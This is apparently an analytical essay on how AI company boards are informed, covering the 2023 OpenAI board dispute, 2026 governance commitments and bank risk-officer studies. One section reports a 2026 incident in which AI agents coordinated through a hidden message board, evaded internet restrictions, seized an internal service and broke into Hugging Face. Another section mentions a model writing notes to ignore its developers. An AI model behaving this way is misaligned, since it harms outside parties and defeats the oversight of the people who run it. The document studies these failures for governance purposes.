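The theory also suggests separating advice from monitoring. Christiano hopes to provide expertise and assistance as a member of the SSC, so an executive who wants his help with a problem must describe it to someone who can vote to stop the release. The executive could instead consult a confidential panel of researchers with no vote, but the panel, like the advisers on a two-tier board, would leave the monitors no better informed.

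The last option is to penalise silence, and the penalty needed depends on how likely discovery is. If the chance of discovery is 25%, the executive must lose three times as much from exposure as they would gain from secrecy, but if it is 50%, a loss equal to the gain is enough. Larger penalties don't always produce more disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) recounts a 2017 result by Dye in which a seller who faces higher damages for hiding information discloses less, although in the paper's own model higher damages can lead companies to disclose everything sooner. Dye's result may not apply to boards, because a buyer who expects compensation has less to fear from a seller's silence, while directors get no compensation for what an executive hides from them.

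Penalizing executives for withholding incidents they know about also gives them a reason to avoid finding out, so the penalty has to come with a duty to search for incidents. One way to combine the two is to require the chief executive to sign a quarterly statement that either lists every incident above a set severity or confirms that a proper search found none, so that hiding an incident would require lying in writing.

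## What OpenAI's board was told before it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within five days. Most of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so this is the best-documented dispute over what an AI company's chief executive told its board. The case ended in a verdict for OpenAI in May 2026, but neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether Altman had misled the board.

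Altman sat on the board with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outside members signed the dismissal.

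### Four disputed episodes

McCauley agreed under oath that six incidents had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman, in an exchange published in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). The lawyer described each incident and she mostly just answered yes, so her answers show that the incidents mattered to the board but add few details. Three of the incidents concern things the board says it should have been told about OpenAI's products. A fourth dispute, over a venture fund, comes from Toner's deposition.

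OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She said this didn't surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and that it led her to believe Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about not being told of such a large launch. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but on this point her account matches Toner's and McCauley's. The disagreement seems to be over why nobody told the board. Directors can't question or delay a release they haven't heard about, even though a product launch is not itself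 a safety incident or a capability result.

The complaint about GPT-4 is that Altman falsely said the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release, had approved each of three enhancements to the model. McCauley agreed that this statement was one factor in the dismissal. In the published exchange she doesn't explain how the directors found out otherwise or which enhancements lacked approval, so this is the least well supported of the four complaints. Altman might also have been mistaken about what the panel had approved. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which suggests that its early decisions may not have been easy to follow.

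Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, described the release in testimony reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She said the model itself posed no huge risk, but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. The board heard about the release from an employee, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. The employee stopped McCauley as she left a board meeting and asked whether she had heard about a "breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it.

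McCauley confirmed under oath that Altman's failure to disclose the India test counted against him, but the story of the employee rests on the magazine's reporting. It also matters whether Altman knew, when he briefed the board, that the test had skipped the review. If he didn't, the information was lost before it reached him, and he didn't withhold it. That is plausible, because he doesn't seem to have been well informed about everything at OpenAI. In September 2022 Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, gave him a written list of complaints, which Field quotes. One was that he would tell her some area was failing while also saying he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong.

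Upward loss can't explain the last episode, which concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that invests in other companies. At a dinner, founders and investors asked D'Angelo how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board and Altman to find out. Toner testified that in the exchange that followed, the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They objected that he had not disclosed this while sitting on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name temporarily, to get it started quickly. The emails could probably show what he had told the directors and when.

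The directors found out about ChatGPT from social media, the India test from an employee, and the fund's ownership from a dinner conversation. They learned of all three by chance, not in a regular briefing.

### Private approaches and the memos

Toner testified that the move to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. Isaac (2024), a *New York Times* reporter, had already revealed that Murati also approached the board about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the dismissal. According to Toner, what the two executives said added significantly to concerns the directors already had.

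In his October 2025 deposition, excerpted in *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he talked only to the three outside directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots, so he wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He also wrote a separate memo about Brockman.

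One section of the memo covered GPT-4 Turbo. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports Murati's testimony that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model didn't need to go through the safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "no". According to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, she checked with Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, whose account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. On her account, Altman misled her about a safety process, and the outside directors learned of it only because other executives showed them the messages.

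At the trial, Musk's lawyer instead contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review at all, and asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, or a chief executive who failed to give it complete and reliable information. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Schizer estimated Musk's side had paid him between $300,000 and $375,000. His view of what boards should tolerate is reasonable, but the assumption that there was no review conflicts with Murati's testimony.

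The memos contained written evidence that the directors could not have obtained from Altman, but also much that nobody had checked. Sutskever admitted that he never spoke to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo and didn't know whether the safety board had reviewed it. He also hadn't checked Murati's claims about Altman's and Brockman's previous jobs. The memo listed other people the directors could talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had. Asked why he hadn't approached the people it named, he said it "didn't occur to me". He still thought second-hand knowledge could be useful, but only as an "invitation for further investigation".

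### The dismissal and Altman's return

The directors named Murati interim chief executive, and her support would have helped them a great deal. But she pressed them for a fuller justification and later testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". According to Toner, Murati never told her staff how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the decision to dismiss Altman. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail, without realising that her own position could decide the outcome.

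Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, offered to hire the whole staff. More than 750 employees, with Murati listed first, signed a letter threatening to accept. Sutskever signed too, and later said he had thought OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. When Altman came back, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed.

### Altman's answer, the 2024 review and the verdict

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called "misunderstandings", according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He also described "a breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion" with the directors. Under questioning from Musk's lawyer, he rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy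 businessperson'*. If he is right about the misunderstandings, he may have seen some of the episodes as ordinary omissions by a busy executive, and only the directors may have seen a pattern.

Murati's sworn testimony helps Altman in one respect, because it doesn't support the idea that she went to the board to report a hidden safety problem. She described her concerns as "completely management related" and said that she had wanted him to remain chief executive. But *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) cites an *Atlantic* article in which Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks. The two statements are compatible if she thought bad management would become dangerous as the technology advanced.

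After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI said the firm had found a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board. According to OpenAI, the firm also found that concerns about product safety or security had not caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

OpenAI never published a report of the investigation. The *New Yorker* found that WilmerHale had given its findings in oral briefings. Altman said he believed every director who joined after his return had received the briefings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie". Critics also questioned the choice of people in charge of the review. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor for the board, and McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about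 him. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Without a written report, outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale examined each of the four episodes or what it concluded about them.

The verdict in Musk's lawsuit neither clears Altman of misleading the board nor confirms the directors' testimony. Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims without needing to decide whether the directors' testimony was accurate. Musk said he would appeal.

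Most of the witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending the most controversial decision of their careers. Murati and Sutskever have founded their own AI companies, although Sutskever still holds a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Altman was defending his job, since Musk wanted the court to remove him.

### Did strict monitoring come first?

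The order of events only partly supports the theory that strict monitoring made Altman withhold information. OpenAI launched the Startup Fund in 2021, before the closer monitoring, which Toner dates to the summer of 2022, when the board saw a demonstration of GPT-4. She testified that D'Angelo realised how fast the technology was advancing and became a more engaged director. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later without notifying the board, which fits the theory. But by then Toner was already used to hearing little. She said in an interview that Altman had been withholding information "for years" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

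Sutskever's deposition is harder to reconcile with Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive confides in a friendly board. He had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened, but thought it was not feasible until departures left a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". This suggests that Sutskever, himself a board member, considered the board that heard nothing about ChatGPT to be friendly to Altman.

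The same testimony shows a drawback of friendly boards that the model leaves out because it has only one informed insider. Sutskever was both a director and an executive, and he seems to have said little to the outside directors about removing Altman while he thought most of the board was on Altman's side. A friendly board may hear more from the chief executive and less from everyone else. Faleye's results seemed to favour putting senior staff on the board, but doing so didn't prevent this silence at OpenAI.

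The events of April 2023 don't fit the model neatly either. Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest, since a Quora product used AI models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner testified that the directors had already discussed such conflicts in detail and had agreed to rule out only people closely involved with companies training rival frontier models, which Quora wasn't doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside the company. Toner concluded that the two were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become more active. If she was right, they responded to closer monitoring by trying to remove the director who was doing it.

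Adams and Ferreira assume that owners choose the board. OpenAI's nonprofit had no owners, and Altman helped choose the directors who supervised him. The directors considered adding an AI safety expert, and they discussed Paul Christiano, who joined in 2026, among other candidates. Toner testified that Altman contributed significantly to a deadlock over this and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background instead. An executive with that much influence over appointments has less need to withhold information from the board, because he can try to fill it with people who won't object to what he tells them.

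### Other explanations

Altman's habits explain more of the record than the board's strictness does. Murati testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported, and that problems with him continued after his return. His subordinates couldn't overrule him, so fear of being overruled can't explain what he allegedly told them. People on a call after the dismissal said that the board pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception and that he replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the *New Yorker* he didn't remember saying it.

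OpenAI was also moving very fast. Murati's list of complaints from September 2022 described a company trying to do everything, and quickly, under constant pressure to change priorities. Such a company could easily launch a product or let a partner start a test without anyone thinking to inform the board. Haste is a less convincing reason for not mentioning the test in India during hours of briefing, and it doesn't explain why the fund's ownership stayed undisclosed for so long.

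Altman may have thought that the board had little to offer. In the friendly-boards model, an executive who benefits greatly from control and expects no useful advice tells the board nothing if it has any independence, so this could explain silence towards even a friendly board. Sutskever called the directors inexperienced "in board matters" and said he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings. Altman's preference for commercial candidates suggests that he wanted a different kind of advice. But the board saw GPT-4 well before the public did, and Altman hasn't said that he considered its advice worthless.

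Altman's financial position fits the theory better. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), he has repeatedly said he has no direct equity in OpenAI, and he confirmed in court that he holds only an indirect interest through the start-up investor Y Combinator. In the model, executives with a small stake in the outcome give more weight to keeping control, so they withhold information more readily. Concern for OpenAI's mission could have given Altman a stake in the outcome, as shares would, but nobody can measure how much it did.

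Personal distrust came too late to explain the events of 2022, but it probably made matters worse in the final weeks. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her. McCauley testified that Altman then misrepresented her as saying that Toner should obviously leave. By then, each side had reason to doubt how the other would use information.

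Most likely, Altman already tended to tell the board little, the pace of work made this worse, and the directors began monitoring him more closely partly because he told them little. Strict monitoring may have made him more reticent in 2023. But a friendlier board would probably not have learned about ChatGPT any sooner, since the board was already fairly friendly when ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

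### What executives and directors may have learned

Altman's return could make other chief executives either more or less candid with their boards. He got his job back because the staff and the main investor supported him, which suggests that a popular executive has less to fear from an angry board than its legal powers imply. In the models where executives hide information to protect their jobs, having less to fear should make them more candid. But it also weakens the penalty for being caught, so an executive who withholds information may now feel safer doing so.

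Executives below Altman had more reason to be discouraged from speaking to directors. Sutskever and Murati supplied the evidence, then signed the letter asking for Altman's return, and both left OpenAI in 2024. The *New Yorker* reported that after Murati began building her own company, Josh Kushner, an investor close to Altman, called her to say he was "concerned about" her reputation. A representative for Kushner said this account did not "convey full context", and Altman said he was unaware of the call. Staff who hear such stories may decide speaking to directors is not worth the risk, especially if they have to do it in secret.

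The lesson for directors is to check what they are told and to prepare their explanation before they act. The outside directors had documents and a majority, but they couldn't persuade the staff, or even the interim chief executive they had chosen, that the dismissal was justified. They could have tested the memos' weaker claims by interviewing the people named in them, and a written account of the confirmed episodes would have given employees a basis for judging the decision. If the board had regularly asked for a list of planned launches and skipped safety reviews, it might also have learned about ChatGPT and India early enough to respond with something milder than dismissal.

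## What AI company boards were told about safety in 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI has put in writing much of what its directors are supposed to be told, and Anthropic has done the same for its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. These commitments are firmest for model releases. But OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 arose from training runs and internal tests, and the company has not said when its directors first learned of the earlier warnings.

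### What the documents promise

The table lists the main promises in the two companies' published documents. OpenAI Ireland is the subsidiary that supplies OpenAI's models in the European Union, and its directors oversee the most serious risks there.

| Who receives it | What they receive | When | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's SSC | Reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release | "Regular" | Company leadership, at least for major releases |
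| OpenAI's SSC | Any further report it demands | On request | Company leadership |
| OpenAI's full board | Briefings on safety and security | "Periodic" | Not stated |
| The SSC and OpenAI Ireland's directors | Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework | When the company makes them | Not stated |
| Anthropic's board and the Trust (2025 policy) | A decision to deploy a model, with its Capability Report | Before deployment | The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
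| The Trust | Notice of certain key board actions | In advance | Not stated |

Anthropic's promise about deployment is the most useful to a director because it sets a deadline the director can check. OpenAI's wording is less specific. In September 2024 it promised the SSC regular reports, but "regular" could mean every week or twice a year. Its Preparedness Framework gives the committee "visibility into processes", which might show directors how the company tests its models but not the result of a particular test.

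None of these promises sets a deadline for telling directors about an incident. If a risk of severe harm develops suddenly, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the Safety Advisory Group to handle the report urgently and calls for the group's chair to coordinate with company leadership. This emergency procedure doesn't mention the board's SSC.

Much of the reporting also depends on a model's release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models and only in some cases to models the company uses internally. The Preparedness Framework covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, but the reports it requires go to the Safety Advisory Group. A model that OpenAI never intends to release could therefore cause serious trouble without the company being required to report to its directors.

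Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview that Fortune (2025) published, that the SSC covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. The committee had four members at the time. Someone has to choose what these part-time directors see, and under these documents the company's leadership mostly does.

### Kolter's testimony

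The best evidence that OpenAI's directors do learn about problems is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit on 12 May 2026. He said the SSC had formally requested two delays and met no pushback. In the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he added that the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review.

This counts against a simple account in which executives hide safety problems from directors. A committee that hears nothing worrying has no reason to ask for a delay, and executives trying to hide bad results would be unlikely to keep answering its requests for data. The lack of resistance also suggests that OpenAI's leaders don't always value control over release dates as much as the friendly-boards model requires.

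Kolter's testimony is limited evidence because he was describing his own committee's work in a case in which OpenAI was a defendant. Nobody has published which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what prompted them. The delays may have been short enough for executives to accept easily. His testimony also concerns release reviews, where directors know that tests have taken place and can ask for the results. Under the theory, executives would be fairly open in those reviews.

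In the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, gave testimony somewhat at odds with Kolter's. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, Taylor replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objected that this ignores the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. Taylor was answering a question about research, so he may not have meant to describe oversight. But if the nonprofit does leave safety work to the company, its committee has to judge the company largely on evidence the company provides.

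### Who knew what before the Hugging Face breach

Kolter testified two weeks before an OpenAI team first saw signs of what became the Hugging Face incident, so his testimony doesn't cover how the committee learned of it. The fullest record is the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, and the table uses its dates. The "agents" are AI models working through long tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have known |
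|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | That team |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and noticed the message board | On-call responders, who advised that stopping the test was not required |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Responders found that someone or something had taken control of it | Incident responders |
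| 6–7 July | OpenAI told the service's developer about a security flaw, then restarted its hacking tests | Not stated |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer | Nobody had yet made the connection |
| 19 July | Another alert led responders to begin shutting the tests down | Incident responders |
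| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face | Executive leadership, through regular reports during the response |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced the incident | The public |

Staff had the important facts well before the break-in. One team had seen both the messages and the internet access more than six weeks earlier, and the responders' findings on 27 June left two weeks for someone to act. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the report as an account of several signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

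According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the message board in early July and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board on 27 June. By this account, the information seems to have been lost on its way up from the people who handled the alert to the people who ran incident response.

The report also suggests why the information stopped there. Different teams saw different pieces, and OpenAI writes that such behaviour doesn't always fit its existing categories of safety and security incidents. A security responder could reasonably have seen a noisy test where an alignment researcher would have seen models working together to get around their restrictions. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning, which was not in place at the time, would have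 alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

But the statement about what leaders knew covers only the messages, not the takeover of the internal service, which responders had discovered by 5 July. Within about two days, OpenAI took that service offline, changed its defences, told an outside supplier about a flaw and restarted the hacking tests. Someone with authority probably approved at least part of this. The report doesn't say whether that person was an executive, or whether any executive considered telling the SSC. OpenAI notified the supplier within a day and could have notified its own safety committee just as fast.

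OpenAI wrote this account itself, which is a reason for caution, because information getting lost on its way up is a less damaging explanation for its executives than withholding. Still, the report is hardly flattering, since OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and gives enough dates for outsiders to see how long the company missed them. The outside assessors OpenAI brought in studied how the models behaved, not which executives knew about it.

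Other evidence makes it harder to believe that executives knew nothing. In a letter to Altman, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) quoted an OpenAI employee who told *Time* that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". If many employees knew that, some executives probably did too. Blumenthal also cited researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents calling themselves OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had learned of the posts by June and moved to cut off the agents' access. If they are right, then weeks before the break-in, someone at the company had already dealt with a second place where its agents were coordinating.

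### When the safety committee heard

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July is the earliest public sign that the SSC knew of the break-in. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. The company had linked its agents to Hugging Face only the day before, so directors seem to have heard about the break-in itself very quickly. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review. OpenAI also planned to take the finished review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

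In the first days of an incident, an executive can leave a board with a wrong impression without hiding anything. The first briefings can't have been complete, because OpenAI was still working out what had happened. On 21 July it called one of the models involved "pre-release", but a week later it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. Directors who heard the first description might have thought that a dangerous product was about to reach customers, when the more pressing question was how OpenAI supervised models it didn't plan to release.

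OpenAI has not said publicly when the committee learned about the warnings in May and June or the takeover in early July. The technical report says only that the SSC provides "independent Board-level oversight" and that the company's repairs have gone through its usual safety governance. The report gives no dates for this oversight, so the committee could have been worried about the tests since June or could have first heard of them on 20 July.

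Two sets of outsiders have asked whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures. One of them, Not For Private Gain, wrote in early September that it didn't know, and it wants the answer in the annual public report that the company owes under its restructuring agreements. It also asked for the written resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. The resolution could settle whether management must report incidents to the committee or the committee only has a right to ask about them.

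In his letter of 9 September, Blumenthal asked when the committee had learned of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether the company or the board had rejected or failed to carry out any of its recommendations. The last question is useful because readers can learn little from two agreed delays about the advice that executives turned down. He requested answers by 24 September. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, although it may have answered him privately.

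The procedures OpenAI has announced since the incident could improve the flow of information to executives. The company is writing rules on which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may decide to pause a test. These rules directly address the failure on 27 June, because a responder who sees agents coordinating across separate tests would no longer have to work out alone whether it matters.

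The new rules, as published, let any OpenAI employee flag an incident for public disclosure, and Fried and Sabin reported that employees who are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. But neither their account nor the plan in the technical report includes a step for telling the board's SSC. Some people write to the committee anyway, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni did in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI dismissed them.

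Public disclosure may partly fill the gap. OpenAI says it will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Directors can read these notices, so an executive could keep such a case from them for only a couple of weeks. But complex cases involving other companies, as the Hugging Face incident would have been, go on a slower track with no fixed deadline, so directors still depend on someone choosing to tell them about the worst incidents.

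### What a written report can leave out

An accurate report can still mislead readers who don't know what the investigators were unable to see. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied how the agents behaved in the Hugging Face incident and published their findings in August. Blumenthal's letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI set the terms of their study and gave them data from only one week of the agents' activity. Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had refused any of the two organisations' requests.

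A study of one week could not cover both the message board that staff noticed in May and the break-in in July. Someone who read only that study might learn a lot about how the agents behaved without seeing how long the warnings had been building up. OpenAI had said in July that the two organisations would publish the terms and scope of their work, so readers could at least look there for the study's limits.

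OpenAI's directors may have seen far more than the outside organisations did, so this isn't evidence that information was withheld from the board. If the directors relied on the published study, or on a summary of it, they would have the same gap in their knowledge as any other reader. Directors at any AI company could guard against this by asking which records the authors saw and whether the rest might change the conclusions.

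The same problem arises with reports that staff write before a release. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports, which describe the protections on a dangerous model, are supposed to list any notable limitations in their information. This should help the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the reports, but a director who gets only a summary may never learn of those limitations.

### Withholding, upward loss or unknown

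No public document shows that an executive at OpenAI or Anthropic knowingly kept a safety matter from the board in 2026, but this offers limited reassurance because the records that would show it are private. In the 2023 dispute, too, outsiders learned most of what they know from sworn testimony more than two years later.

The team's observation in May and the alert of 27 June are the best examples of information being lost on its way up the company. In both cases OpenAI has identified a group of staff who had the information, and for the June alert it has also said that the leaders above them did not have it. The evidence would be even stronger if OpenAI published the messages showing whether the responders passed on what they had found.

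The takeover of the internal service in early July is one of the unknowns. It was serious enough for a formal security incident, but OpenAI has not said which executives heard about it. They may have known and thought it was a technical fault that the company had fixed, which would be an honest mistake about what directors needed to hear. They may have known that it raised awkward questions about restarting the tests. Or they may never have heard about it. The posts on the German website are another unknown, and the researchers have only inferred that OpenAI knew about them in June.

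It is also unclear whether executives held back news of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. The earliest happened in October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure, when a model uploaded material to a public file-sharing service without asking the user. In another, an unreleased model wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from its developers, and OpenAI found 27 affected notes. OpenAI may have discovered some of the six only after the break-in, when it searched the records of millions of earlier training and test runs.

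Not For Private Gain noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, after staff accidentally left the models in test environments with no proper barrier to the internet. Anthropic published an investigation of three such incidents on 30 July. Its promise to share Capability Reports before deployment would not by itself have informed its directors of these incidents, because the incidents happened during testing.

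### How the predictions fare

The record fits the prediction that directors learn of incidents later than of capability results, but can't confirm it. By 18 August, OpenAI had announced that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities and that the company was slowing some training in response. According to Blumenthal's letter, OpenAI acknowledged when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. Both findings were unwelcome, and OpenAI disclosed them by launch day. A team noticed the message board in May, but its existence became public only in August. These dates show only when the information became public, and the SSC may have heard any of it much sooner.

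Directors were also expected to hear about incidents from people other than the chief executive. In this case, Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI's staff realised that their own agents had done it. A director who followed technology news could therefore have known about the attack before OpenAI's executives knew who was behind it.

The theory holds that executives are most likely to hide incidents that are minor, internal and already fixed, and the evidence for this is suggestive. OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which had an outside victim, a day after working out its own role. It told the public nothing about the early July takeover, which had no outside victim and looked fixed, until after the break-in. An executive choosing what to hide would have produced this pattern, but so would an honest one who judged that the takeover was over. The break-in would also have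 been very hard to hide.

The disclosed incidents help directors judge how much a quarter without reports should reassure them. Six incidents in roughly a year is about 1.5 a quarter. If incidents occur independently at that rate, only about 22% of quarters pass without one. If executives report half of them, a director who hears nothing for a whole quarter should think there is a 53% chance that at least one incident went unreported. At first, it makes little difference to the director whether an executive withheld the incident or it was lost on the way up, because the sensible response in both cases is to ask.

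Kolter testified that the committee often obtained information by asking for it. Executives may have become less forthcoming after the restructuring agreements confirmed the committee's power in October 2025, which would fit the prediction that executives volunteer less once a board can stop releases. But any careful reviewer asks for more data, and nobody has published how often executives raised problems unprompted before the agreements.

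Testing the remaining predictions would require records that no AI company has published, such as the dates when executives and directors each learned of a problem. OpenAI's technical report gives the times of many of the agents' actions to the minute, but it doesn't give the date when anyone first told the SSC.

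## Officers and outside reviewers who report directly to the board

A direct reporting line gives directors a source of information besides the chief executive. This source is usually an officer, such as the head of risk or audit, and sometimes an outside reviewer. The reporting line can narrow the gap between what directors know and what the chief executive knows, even if the chief executive becomes no more candid.

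### What makes a reporting line direct

A formal reporting line from the head of safety to the board may mean very little. If the chief executive hires the officer, sets their bonus and can dismiss them, the officer has good reason to clear bad news with the chief executive first. Under a stronger arrangement, a board committee appoints the officer, approves their pay and the department's budget, and must agree to any dismissal. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, requires part of this arrangement by making a bank's board responsible for appointing and removing the chief risk officer and the head of internal audit.

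The officer also needs a way to send directors documents that nobody has softened. One method is to send each report to the committee and the chief executive at the same time, and let the chief executive attach comments but not change the text. A dated list of every serious incident is better than a summary, because it is harder to slant and directors can check it against what management told them.

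In the friendly-boards model, if an officer tells the board a share r of what only the executive would otherwise have known, the information gap shrinks from c to c(1 − r). The executive's choice doesn't change, because speaking or staying silent matters only when the officer hasn't told the board. The officer therefore reduces the executive's gains and losses from speaking in the same proportion. An executive who would have kept quiet without the officer still keeps quiet, unless discovery brings a penalty.

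The officer may have to be very reliable. In the earlier example with b = 10, a strict board that hears nothing from the executive serves the owners better than a friendly one only if the gap is below about 0.3%. If the gap started at 10%, the officer would have to pass on 97% of what the executive withholds to bring it below that limit. The standard is this high because monitoring achieves very little in the example. If directors found it ten times easier to oppose the executive, the limit would rise to about 4.6%, and an officer who passed on just over half would be enough.

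None of this helps with facts that the officer never learns. A direct line removes anyone between the officer and the board, but information must still pass through the same people to reach the officer.

### Banks in the financial crisis

The financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 let researchers compare the performance of banks that had organised their risk departments differently. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) recorded how banks were governed at the end of 2006, then measured shareholders' returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and return on equity over the two crisis years. Their sample had 372 banks, but they could establish the risk officer's reporting line for only about 85, mostly large ones. They checked 25 of the other banks at random, and none had published all the details they needed.

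Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had significantly better returns on both measures, which in most cases meant smaller losses. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the rest of the sample. Most of the other risk arrangements Aebi and colleagues examined had no significant relation to performance. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some tests they did worse.

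That last result would make sense if independent directors are only as useful as the information they get. But Aebi and colleagues favour a different explanation, that boards had pushed their banks to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. They also cite conflicting evidence from Cornett and co-authors, who studied about 300 American banks and found that those with more independent boards did better in the crisis.

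Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the strength of banks' whole risk departments with an index of features including whether the chief risk officer is a senior executive, how the officer's pay compares with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee is. Large American banks that scored well before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it. An earlier version of the study, which covered 74 banks, also found that high-scoring banks held fewer of the private mortgage securities that were so damaging in the crisis. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher returns on assets in the next.

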